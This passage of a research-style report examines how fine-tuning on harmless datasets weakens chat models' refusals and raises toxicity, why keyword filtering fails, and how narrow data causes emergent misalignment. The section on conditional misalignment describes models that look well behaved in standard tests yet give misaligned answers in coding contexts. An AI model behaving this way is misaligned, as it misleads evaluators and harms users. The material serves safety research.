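These replies had also passed Meta's safeguards, a safety classifier and a word list that checked each message before the user saw it. If either flagged a message, the bot changed the subject instead. Xu and colleagues' 2023 paper also tested the smaller, 3-billion-weight version of BlenderBot 3 without these safeguards, on contexts from the public conversations. In safe contexts, 1.8% of its replies were unsafe. In contexts at three increasingly adversarial levels, the figures were 10.0%, 20.4% and 35.8%. Unsafe replies thus became more common as real users' conversations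 became more adversarial, as in the laboratory tests, although this test included no pretrained model for comparison.

The public figures cannot show how much of this behaviour BlenderBot 3 inherited from OPT. The bot also used internet searches and its saved notes about each user when writing replies. A false claim about an election could come from the pretrained weights, a web page the bot had just found, or something the user had said earlier, and the published counts combine all three.

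## What happens when a chat model already trained for safety is fine-tuned again

BlenderBot 3 started from a purely pretrained model. Many teams now start from an instruction-tuned model, which retains harmful tendencies from pretraining but has also learned to suppress them. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken that suppression, because the fine-tuning loss does not reward the model for keeping it. The wrapper account and the theory of elasticity both predict this.

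A simple way to separate the influences is to write the log-odds of a harmful reply in context *x* as a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = a(x) - s(x) + d(x)$$

After further fine-tuning, a chat model's rate of harmful replies depends on the tendency it inherited from pretraining, how much of that tendency is still suppressed, and anything the new data teach. The pretrained model's rate reflects only the inherited tendency. If further fine-tuning only erodes the suppression, harmful replies become more common until they reach the pretrained rate, and then stop increasing. A rate above that level means the new data taught the model to produce harmful replies, so inheritance can't be the whole explanation. Checking this requires measuring the same model after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after the further fine-tuning.

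### Toxicity at three stages

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) made these measurements on small open models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 instructions and answers not intended to contain toxic content.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which makes fine-tuning cheap enough for a single modest graphics processor. For each original weight matrix *W*, LoRA's added weights form two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, give the formula for the resulting weights:

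$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*, and *α* scales the addition. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for it, or 0.4% as many. *B* normally starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. Everything the model learned earlier is still in *W*, but its replies depend on the sum of *W* and the addition, and even a small addition can change them.

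Hawkins and colleagues tested the models on 2,400 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were randomly chosen openings from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 were openings from the same dataset with high scores for severe toxicity, and 400 concerned race, gender, age or religion. Each model generated up to 50 tokens with greedy decoding. The researchers then used a classifier to detect abuse aimed at groups, which is narrower than rudeness in general.

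| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly | Share of the reduction undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 2B (second generation) | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 90% |
| Gemma 2B (first generation) | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 197% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% | none |
| Phi-3 mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% | unknown |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% | unknown |

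Instruction tuning reduced toxicity in all four models with a public pretrained version, and Zhang and colleagues later found much the same for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on Dolly then reversed most of the reduction in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. With 2,400 prompts, a rate of about 7% has a margin of error of roughly one percentage point, so neither model's final rate is distinguishable from its pretrained rate. This result would be expected if the models inherited their toxicity from pretraining and the second round of fine-tuning removed almost all of the suppression.

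The first-generation Gemma does not fit. Its odds of a toxic reply ended up 1.8 times those of the pretrained model, so even a complete loss of suppression would not account for the increase. Llama 2 doesn't fit either, because it stayed well below its pretrained rate. (The paper's text gives its change as a fall of 0.1 points, but the table shows 0.5. Either could be chance.)

Hawkins and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether fine-tuned models are forgetting their safety training or learning from the new data. If they are forgetting, each model should return to its own pretrained rate of toxic output, whereas if they are learning, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should converge on a similar rate. Their results give some support to convergence. All six models finished between 5.8% and 8.8%, although they had started between 0.6% and 6.3%. Among the four with known pretrained rates,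 the most and least toxic pretrained models had swapped ranks after fine-tuning.

Four models are too few to settle this, and the study reports only one Dolly run for each. It also doesn't fine-tune the pretrained versions on Dolly, which would be a useful control. These versions have no safety training to lose, so any change in their toxicity would have to come from the new data or the training procedure.

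The severe openings account for most of the increase. On these, the first-generation Gemma's rate rose from 1.5% to 14.6%, compared with 0.5% to 3.7% on the random openings. Before further fine-tuning, Llama 2's chat version was no less toxic than the pretrained model on the random openings (2.8% against 2.2%), so there was little suppression to remove there.

Hawkins and colleagues also tested popular models that other people had fine-tuned and published. On the severe openings, a German version of Llama 3.1 produced toxic text 5.7% of the time and a Chinese version 10.2%, compared with 7.2% for the instruction-tuned original. A customer-support version of the first-generation Gemma had an overall rate of 2.4%, much closer to the original's 1.1% than to the 8.8% after fine-tuning on Dolly. None of the published models they examined came with safety test results, so someone choosing between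 them would have had no warning of these differences.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Most research on this problem measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Models learn to refuse largely through training after pretraining, so when a model stops refusing, that is good evidence that the suppression of harmful outputs has weakened. It is less direct evidence about whether the model will produce insults, because a model can help with fraud while staying polite.

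In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) wrote 330 harmful requests based on the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. They fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instruction datasets for one epoch and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst rating.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
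|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Alpaca, like Dolly, is a collection of general instructions and answers. The same model's starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. Qi and colleagues followed Meta's recommended settings for Llama 2. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally did more damage to the model's safety, but more epochs did not always.

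Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2 became much more willing to answer harmful requests after training on Dolly, while Hawkins and colleagues found no increase in its toxicity after training on the same dataset. Qi and colleagues updated all the weights and Hawkins and colleagues used LoRA, which may partly explain the difference. Refusing a harmful request and declining to continue a hateful sentence may also be separate behaviours, so fine-tuning could damage one without the other.

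*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two training methods directly. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca and measured the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model and method | Unsafe answers: before / 100 examples / 5,000 examples | MMLU: before / 100 examples / 5,000 examples |
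|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, all weights | 6.2% / 75.4% / 71.2% | 68.6% / 55.0% / 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 6.2% / 2.4% / 44.8% | 68.6% / 68.2% / 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5, all weights | 7.3% / 63.6% / 57.9% | 74.3% / 69.7% / 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 7.3% / 4.5% / 9.1% | 74.3% / 74.2% / 71.7% |

One hundred harmless examples were enough to remove most refusals when training could change every weight. But the settings were harsh, with five passes through the data at 2.5 times the learning rate Qi and colleagues used for Llama 2. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored close to chance on MMLU, so it had lost far more than its safety training. No developer would release that model, so its 71.2% result is weak evidence about careful fine-tuning.

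The LoRA results are more relevant to ordinary practice. LoRA seemed to protect both models at 100 examples, but that run made only about 20 updates to the weights. With 5,000 examples, Llama answered 44.8% of harmful requests unsafely but lost only about three points on MMLU, so a team that checked only general ability would probably have missed the change. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar loss in Llama 3.1 8B, which refused only 60.5% to 65.5% of harmful prompts across three tests after LoRA training on OpenOrca, another general instruction dataset.

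Guo and colleagues also looked for the lost refusals inside Llama. They read off word scores at each layer, as Lee and colleagues had done with GPT-2, and compared words that begin refusals with words that begin compliant answers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those for compliant words rose earlier and went higher. The model apparently still computed something like a refusal, but the new behaviour outweighed it.

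In another test, researchers left the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged but made it begin its answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". For a version of Llama that had received 10,000 extra safety examples before the harmless fine-tuning, unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. For a version with only 256 extra examples, they fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. This fits the idea that the ability to refuse survives fine-tuning. However, a refusal is also the most likely continuation of an apology in ordinary text, so part of the effect may have little to do with safety training.

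Copying the last layer's internal numbers from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words. This is the strongest-looking result, but it is less informative than the others about where the damage occurred. The last layer's numbers almost completely determine the next word, so copying them should restore nearly 100% of the preference wherever the damage is.

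### Why results differ so much

The choice of harmless examples can matter more than their number. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on unsafe answers and another on preferences for safe ones. They scored each Dolly and Alpaca example by whether a training step on it would move the weights more towards the unsafe copy or the safe one. They then grouped the examples by score into sets of 1,000 and fine-tuned a separate model on each set.

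Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 79.8% of harmful questions after training on the riskiest group of examples from Dolly, and to 4.7% after training on the least risky group. Larger models showed the same pattern. Qwen3 32B gave unsafe answers 28.9% of the time after training on the riskiest group and 2.0% after the least risky, even though the researchers had computed the risk scores on a model a quarter of its size.

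Safety can also decline unevenly during training. As Qwen3 8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights at first moved quickly towards the unsafe copy, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, yet the score dropped below 1. A short trial run that looks safe may therefore be a poor guide to a longer run on the same data.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* examines differences between runs that should be equivalent. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and on an equal-sized subset of Alpaca, after removing any safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and saved the model after each of five epochs. They tested the models on 440 harmful requests.

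Compliance rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase varied. Two Llama models fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs, with different seeds but otherwise identical training, complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. The researchers sampled the replies at random, which accounts for some of this gap. Results also varied more across repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model than across repeated tests of the original. A difference of a few points between two fine-tuned models, each trained and tested once, may therefore be due to chance.

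The researchers tested whether the training procedure itself caused the damage by replacing the Dolly and Alpaca answers with answers that Llama had written to the same questions. Training on these did far less harm, and one epoch on the Dolly version made the model slightly safer. The content or style of the training answers therefore seems to matter more than the act of updating the weights.

This study may not be evidence of lost safety training. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the versions without "Instruct" in their names, which are purely pretrained. If the researchers used those versions, the increase may largely reflect the models learning to follow instructions of any kind.

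Results for specialised models are equally mixed. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to 1.6% of high-risk medical questions, while a medical version called UltraMedical did so for 61.2% and another medical version for 4.8%. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical was consistently safer than its starting model, while three other medical models (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) were less safe. That test involved controlling a robot, so a model's safety on one medical task may not carry over to another.

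Some of the most alarming results may be measurement errors. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small chat models with LoRA on medical, legal and financial data. Llama 3.2 1B at first appeared to lose its safety training because the scoring program counted some refusals as compliance. The program searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" with a straight apostrophe and missed those with a curly one.

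After Paramkusham corrected this, harmful compliance rose by an average of only 3.3 percentage points in the models with safety training. The largest increase was 10.3 points, for the second-generation Gemma fine-tuned on medical data. Searching for fixed phrases is still a crude way to detect refusals, but the corrected results show that specialised fine-tuning does not always seriously damage a model's safety.

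An audit of published models also points to smaller average effects. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared versions of Llama 3.2 1B on several tests of harmful requests. The seven fine-tuned models scored an average of about 3.1 percentage points lower for safety than the instruction-tuned model, less than a fifth of the 17.5-point gap between the instruction-tuned model and the purely pretrained one. Han and Takahashi report a larger average loss, 4.9 points, because they include the pretrained model in the average.

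Those seven models ranged from 14.2 points less safe than the instruction-tuned model to 6.2 points safer. The sample includes models that their makers had deliberately made less safe, so it is not typical. Published versions of Qwen3 1.7B showed no average loss of safety. Fine-tuning can therefore return a model fully to its pretrained behaviour, as it did with two of the models Hawkins and colleagues tested, but this is far from inevitable.

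### How toxic the compliant replies are

Refusal counts leave out what a model writes when it complies. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* uses Perspective API to score the toxicity of every reply to a hate speech request that was not a refusal. As Mistral was fine-tuned on Dolly, both the average and the highest toxicity of these replies rose. The average stayed fairly low, at around 0.3, but some replies scored far higher. Llama also complied more often after fine-tuning, but the average toxicity of its replies changed little.

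One prompt was a request for insults to use against a relative at Easter dinner. Llama's answer, a vague remark about the economy, scored 0.04, while Mistral's list of crude insults scored 0.90. Both counted as compliance in the test. Llama's low score may reflect a lack of ability more than restraint. In another case, the same fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user for a racist request on one attempt and wrote xenophobic abuse on the next.

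The results for GPT-4o-mini, which produced the threat about voting at the start of this report, show why both measures are necessary. After fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, it complied with fewer harmful requests than before, so a test that counted only refusals would have recorded an improvement in safety. OpenAI's logs show that the company checks each fine-tuned model against its usage policies before making it available, and it may apply other safeguards that outsiders can't see. But when the fine-tuned model did comply with a request for hate speech, its replies could be more toxic than the original model's.

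## Why removing sensitive words from the dataset does not solve the problem

GPT-4o-mini produced its threat about voting after training on Dolly, a dataset that is not intended to contain anything toxic. Deleting every Dolly example with an offensive word would probably have left the dataset, and therefore the model, almost unchanged. Developers often filter data this way because it is easy to do and explain. Filtering helps somewhat, mainly with data from the open web, but it can't remove what a model learned in pretraining.

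### What a word screen does to a training set

A word screen deletes every training example that contains a term from a list of offensive or sensitive words. The developer has to choose which part of each example to check. *DialoGPT* describes how Microsoft's team removed Reddit examples if the reply contained a phrase from a large blocklist, but did not apply this rule to the messages being answered. The team also left out many Reddit forums that were likely to contain offensive content. About 147 million conversations remained after these and several other rules.

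Suppose that *n* of the *N* examples in a dataset contain a listed word. Because the fine-tuning loss is an average over examples, the average adjustment to the weights at any one step is also an average:

$$u_{\text{before}} = \frac{N-n}{N}\,u_{\text{kept}} + \frac{n}{N}\,u_{\text{deleted}}, \qquad u_{\text{after}} = u_{\text{kept}}$$

Here *u*<sub>kept</sub> is the average adjustment from the examples that pass the screen, and *u*<sub>deleted</sub> is the average from those that fail it. If no example contains a listed word, *n* is zero and the screen has no effect on training. Roller and colleagues' word list flagged 0.32% of human replies in ConvAI2, so screening with that list would delete about 450 of 140,000.

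Deleting an offensive example stops it from training the model to give offensive replies, but does not train the model to avoid them. If a model becomes less offensive during fine-tuning, the improvement comes from the polite examples, which were already in the dataset before filtering.

This is why Xu and colleagues argue that filtering has to include the pretraining data. They question whether fine-tuning sets need filtering at all, since many are already clean.

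Developers have also applied word lists to pretraining data, with limited success. OpenAI used a blocklist of "bad" words when it assembled GPT-2's training corpus, but Gehman and colleagues still found that 4.3% of the documents scored as toxic. Google's T5 trained on C4, a corpus of web pages examined in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). C4's makers had deleted every page containing a word on a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". PLUG's developers warned that T5 might have seen inappropriate content in pretraining, even though its pretraining text had already been filtered this way.

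### Harmful replies without listed words

DialoGPT shows that a low count of offensive words can be weak evidence of safety. Xu and colleagues used both a word list and the safety classifier to check replies from models and people to their 2,000 Reddit contexts.

| Source of replies | Contained a listed word | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| People on Reddit | 8.8% | 16.5% |
| Reddit-only model, 2.7 billion weights | 4.9% | 19.3% |
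| BST 2.7B | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-2 | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| DialoGPT | 0.1% | 21.4% |

DialoGPT used listed words far less often than people did, but the classifier flagged its replies more often. (The paper's text gives 19.9% for DialoGPT instead of 21.4%, which doesn't change the comparison.) At least 99% of the flagged replies contained no listed word. The screen may well have made DialoGPT less likely to swear, although nobody compared it with a version trained on unscreened data.

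Some of the flags are surely false alarms, but human judges also found 47.2% of DialoGPT's replies unacceptable in the adversarial test. That was the highest share among the five ordinary models, though the margin was not wide enough to rule out chance. DialoGPT replied "They are gross" to the user who called old people gross and "That sounds like fun" to the one looking for things to steal.

Even a model deliberately steered towards cruelty often writes replies that contain no listed words. Xu and colleagues trained a smaller model to write in a chosen style. When the style was set to "cruel", the classifier flagged 85.9% of the model's replies, but only 37.2% contained a listed word. A word filter would have missed more than half of the flagged replies.

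In *GODEL*, Peng, Galley and colleagues (2022) describe a later Microsoft dialogue model with stricter data screening. They filtered its Reddit data for blocked words, removed heavily downvoted replies, and excluded forums that Reddit had banned or marked as unsuitable for work. This cut the data to a quarter of its original size. They acknowledge that social bias and toxicity without "overtly offensive terms" remained in the data, and that GODEL may still produce harmful replies, especially when users try to provoke it.

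Prejudice can also remain in ordinary sentences. Dodge and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, with 294,000 questions that each offered a choice between two ethnicities. One question asked which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The model favoured "Jewish" more than most of the 15 ethnicities tested, and "Arab" less than most.

The researchers then looked for a matching pattern in C4 after its word filter had been applied. Of the positive or negative words in the same paragraph as "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in C4's *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera. This is only a correlation for two groups, but it fits the idea that a model can learn a stereotype from text with no offensive words.

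### Blocking words in the output

A developer can also apply a word list to the finished model by preventing it from generating any listed word. *Post-hoc Utterance Refining Method by Entity Mining for Faithful Knowledge Grounded Conversations* proposes this, using terms from Hatebase (an online collection of hate speech vocabulary) and other sources. Unlike filtering the fine-tuning data, this block applies to everything the model writes, including what it learned in pretraining, but it acts only on individual words.

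Let *p*(*w*) be the model's probability for the next word *w*, and let *B* be the set of listed words. The block sets the probability of every word in *B* to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

$$p'(w) = \frac{p(w)}{1 - \sum_{v \in B} p(v)} \qquad \text{for } w \notin B$$

Blocking a list of words makes every other word more likely by the same factor, including hostile words that are not on the list. Suppose a model has written "People like you are a" and gives 40% of the probability to listed insults, 36% to "disgrace" and 24% to harmless words. With the insults blocked, "disgrace" rises to 60% and the harmless words to 40%, so the chance of a hostile ending falls only from 76% to 60%. GPT-2 could make this kind of substitution, since Lee and colleagues found a value vector in it that promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

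The block also has no effect until the model is about to write a listed word, and by then the sentence may already be hostile.

Xu and colleagues tested word blocking on BST 2.7B in Reddit contexts, using one list from ParlAI, Facebook's dialogue research software, and another from Carnegie Mellon University. To study gender bias, they also tried blocking a list of gendered words.

| Words blocked | Contained a word on the ParlAI list | Flagged by the classifier |
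|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| ParlAI list | 0% | 9.1% |
| Carnegie Mellon list | 0% | 7.9% |
| Gendered words | 1.7% | 9.4% |

Blocking the words on each of two offensive-word lists eliminated those words but reduced the number of flagged replies by only 9% and 21%. With the ParlAI list, the share of flagged replies fell by 0.9 percentage points, although 1.7% of replies had contained a listed word before blocking. Some of the replies generated in their place were therefore probably unsafe too. Blocking gendered words reduced flagged replies almost as much as blocking the ParlAI list, so part of these small reductions may have little to do with offensive vocabulary. In the polite ConvAI2 contexts, the flagged share stayed at 1.8% with the ParlAI list and fell to 1.7% with the other list.

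The blocks did little harm to the quality of replies, as measured by overlap with human-written text. They required few resources but were mostly ineffective, and Xu and colleagues did not pursue them further.

Gehman and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-2, using the same public word list that C4's makers used. The share of non-toxic openings that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 48% to 43%. For toxic openings, the share fell from 88% to 81%. With no opening, the chance that a batch of 25 texts included a toxic one fell from 33% to 27%.

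If every non-toxic opening carried the same risk, the first of these changes would lower that risk from about 2.6% to 2.2% per continuation. Even this may overstate the benefit. Gehman and colleagues point out that toxicity detectors such as Perspective API rely too heavily on swear words and miss subtler abuse, which a word filter leaves in the dataset.

### Words that become harmful in context

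A reply can also be harmful only because of the message before it. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a user applauds a man for using violence, and the bot answers, "I agree, I would like to see this happen." No sensible blocklist would include any of those words, and the same sentence would be harmless as a reply to a plan for a new park.

Sun and colleagues measured how well existing tools detected such replies using the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe replies that a tool catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Given only the replies, Perspective API scored 11.5% on the unsafe ones, far below the 48.1% for random guessing. Adding the context raised its score to 57.7%.

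The score is low partly because every reply in the test looks harmless on its own. The role of context is clearer from a classifier that the researchers trained on their own data to recognise different kinds of unsafe reply. Its overall F1 score was 84.0% with the context and 70.6% without it. A word list that checks replies one at a time also lacks the context, and it cannot learn from examples.

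Users can provoke a bad reply without using offensive words. Crowdworkers who tried to provoke Xu and colleagues' bots often began by swearing at them. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics. After controlling for other factors, they found that the odds of a worker's own message being offensive fell by about 30%, but the odds of the worker marking the bot's reply as unsafe doubled. When independent raters judged the replies, the odds of an unsafe rating rose less, by about 20%. A word filter on users' messages would have missed many of the more effective attacks.

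### No examples of how to answer abuse

A word screen can delete useful examples. Suppose a dataset contains a conversation in which one person uses a slur and the other calmly objects. A screen that checks the whole conversation deletes the objection along with the slur. The model then has one fewer example of how to respond to abuse, and has to rely on what it learned in pretraining.

DialoGPT's developers checked only the replies for sensitive words, which keeps conversations where such a word appears only in the comment being answered. This screen deletes a reply that quotes a slur from the comment to condemn it, but keeps one that just says "exactly". Baheti and colleagues found that Reddit users agree with offensive comments far more often than with safe ones, so screening only the replies could leave many examples of polite-sounding agreement with prejudice. This may have contributed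 to DialoGPT's tendency to agree with offensive comments, although no experiment has isolated the screen's effect.

Xu and colleagues give two examples of exchanges that a safety classifier removes from a training set. In one, a person swears about how ugly someone is, and the reply is "So are you!" In the other, a person claims to hate everyone, and the reply is "I accept that I hate you too." A word list would delete the first exchange but probably keep the second, which contains no swear words. Neither method teaches the model what a good reply would have been.

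Xu and colleagues argue that removing sensitive words from the dataset leaves a model vulnerable, because dialogue models often copy their input and may repeat abusive language they have not learned to handle. Abusive users are also common enough to matter. The paper cites one study in which people used almost 30 times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with another person, and others suggesting that one in ten conversations with bots may include unprovoked abuse.

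The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect. BST 2.7B's fine-tuning data contained little abuse and few examples of how to answer it, so the model's poor results in the adversarial test are consistent with the argument. But those results don't show how much was due to the missing examples and how much to the pretrained weights. Xu and colleagues proposed replacing the bad replies with safe ones instead of deleting the exchanges.

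### Harmless text that a word list deletes

Dodge and colleagues published versions of the C4 corpus with and without its word-list filter, so it is easy to compare them and see how much text a word list can remove.

| Version of C4 | Pages | Tokens | Average tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word screen | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| With the word screen | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
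| Removed by the word screen | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The screen removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the deleted pages were more than three times as long as the ones that remained. One likely reason is that a single listed word was enough to delete a whole page. If a listed word appears with probability *q* at each position, and independently of the other words, the chance that a page of *n* words fails the screen is:

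$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

A filter that deletes every page containing a listed word is more likely to delete long articles, stories and interviews than short pages, even if the long ones use listed words no more often. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a 400-word page has about a 4% chance of deletion, while a 5,000-word page has about a 39% chance. Likewise, a filter that deletes whole conversations is more likely to delete long ones.

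The losses also affect some groups more than others. Dodge and colleagues found that the screen disproportionately removed text in African American English and text discussing LGBTQ+ identities. Filtering with a fixed list removes text containing a listed word whether the writer is using it as an insult, quoting it, or describing themselves. Screening with a toxicity classifier can have a similar effect. Gehman and colleagues warn that filtering with Perspective could remove more text by African American writers, and so make models work less well for people who are not white.

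Removing sensitive words could even make harmful replies more likely for some users. Xu and colleagues cite research in which dialogue systems gave more offensive replies to messages in African American English. It isn't clear that missing training text caused the difference. But if the filter also removes friendly conversations in a dialect, fine-tuning has less chance to correct any harmful associations the model learned about that dialect in pretraining.

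Filtering out sensitive terms is likely to delete even more harmless text than filtering out offensive ones. Xu and colleagues asked pairs of crowdworkers to discuss politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, or sex and relationships. Their safety classifier flagged only 9.6% of the resulting examples. Even if it missed many unsafe messages, most of the discussion was probably acceptable. A therapy or health chatbot would need many such conversations in its training data.

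### Clean-looking data that makes a model worse

In the cases so far, the dataset did not correct harmful behaviour that came from elsewhere. A dataset with no offensive words can also make a model more harmful. The clearest case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 in models fine-tuned on insecure computer code (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026).

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the prompts presented the insecure code as educational, and filtering with a word list does not detect that difference in meaning.

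*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compares obviously wrong advice with subtly wrong advice. Both kinds caused more misalignment than insecure code did, which the researchers attribute to how they generated the advice.

Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for any screening method that looks for obvious signs of harm, including a quick check by a human reader.

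Researchers have since studied many other narrow datasets. The collection that Domingues and colleagues assembled for their benchmark includes about 12,000 examples of bad legal advice, 33,000 of bad medical advice and 15,000 based on numbers. A dataset of number lists may contain hardly any words to screen.

On the persona account, such data makes the model more likely to act as a malicious or careless character in other conversations too. The model could then produce insults or threats that appear nowhere in the data, because it already learned them in pretraining. *Follow the Gradient* also describes a geometric explanation. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap, and strengthening one can strengthen others.

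Mixing in good examples may hide the problem without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared well behaved in standard tests whatever the proportion of insecure code, but with a system prompt about coding, it gave more misaligned answers as that proportion rose. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 followed a similar pattern. A developer could find no offensive words in the data and no bad answers in standard tests, and still release a model that misbehaves in the contexts most like its training data.

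These experiments mostly used data that was harmful by design, so they do not imply that polite conversations would have the same effect. The results also vary greatly between models. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening more thorough than word removal and still make a model misaligned.

One alternative is to screen examples by their effect on the weights. *Follow the Gradient* tests whether insecure-code examples push the weights in the same direction as changes that would make harmful answers more likely. Wang and colleagues used a similar idea to compute risk scores for examples in Dolly and Alpaca. The scores separated dangerous examples from safe ones in datasets where a word list would have found little to delete.

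### What screening does achieve

Filtering a dataset by keyword can prevent it from adding new harm. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on toxic web documents, the chance that at least one of 25 texts generated without a prompt would be toxic rose from 33% to 93%. Developers who fine-tune on unfiltered text from abusive forums should expect something similar, and deleting the most explicit examples is an easy way to reduce the risk.

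The benefit of filtering by word list depends on where the data comes from. In Xu and colleagues' samples, a filter would remove 8.8% of human replies from Reddit but only 0.3% from ConvAI2, whose crowdworkers were told to be polite. The classifier flagged far more of the ConvAI2 replies than the word list did, so a team with a carefully written dataset would learn more by reading the replies the classifier flags than by extending its word list.

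Fine-tuning data needs some kind of check because models readily learn its faults. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) took 11,265 clean instructions and answers and replaced between a quarter and all of the answers with faulty ones. They then fine-tuned small models from six families, with 270 million to 4 billion weights, on the resulting datasets. Models trained on data in which only a quarter of the answers had their letters or words in reverse order followed that pattern almost every time.

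The models also learned from answers that contradicted the facts or the instructions. They followed this pattern in about 70% of their own answers, with perfect grammar, and larger, more capable models were more susceptible. Anyone who opened the file would notice the reversed text, but the false answers were fluent, polite and free of offensive words. Although Scaria and colleagues did not test insults or prejudice, their results show why it is necessary to check what the answers in a dataset mean.

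## Changing what the model reads in pretraining

Removing sensitive words from a fine-tuning set doesn't change the pretrained weights, so a more direct remedy is to change the text that produced them. Xu and colleagues tried this by training several small dialogue models from scratch, each on a different version of the same Reddit comments. They used models with 400 million weights because so many experiments with the 2.7-billion-weight model would have taken too much compute.

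### Removing unsafe comments

The simplest filter deleted an example whenever a safety classifier flagged the reply or the conversation before it, which left 70% of the data. Another filter deleted everything by any author who had more than 12% of their posts flagged, which left 30%. For another model, the researchers replaced half the flagged replies with an invitation to change the subject, such as a suggestion to talk about paddleboarding, and discarded the rest of the flagged examples.

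They then fine-tuned the models on BlenderBot's four polite datasets. The table gives the share of replies in Reddit contexts that a classifier flagged.

| Pretraining data | After pretraining | After polite fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 15.9% | not reported |
| Offensive authors removed | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Unsafe examples removed | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| Unsafe replies replaced with a change of subject | 0.05% | 13.2% |

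Removing unsafe examples cut the odds of a flagged reply by a factor of about three, and the filtered model predicted polite conversation as well as the unfiltered one. Removing text by offensive authors reduced the odds less, although it deleted more than twice as much text. Xu and colleagues suggest that many offensive comments come from people who are usually inoffensive.

The table has no figure for a fine-tuned version of the unfiltered model, so we can't tell how much filtering adds to the effect of polite fine-tuning. The nearest comparison is the 2.7-billion-weight model, which was pretrained on unfiltered data and went from 19.3% to 10.0%. The filtered models finished lower, at 6.4% and 6.8%, but they were also much smaller.

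The model that learned to change the subject had the fewest flagged replies after pretraining, one in 2,000, but only because it changed the subject far too often. In polite conversation, its replies overlapped with human replies only half as much as the other models' did. Fine-tuning on polite conversations stopped this, because people in those datasets answer each other, but the share of flagged replies rose to 13.2%, about twice the rate of the model that had never trained on unsafe examples.

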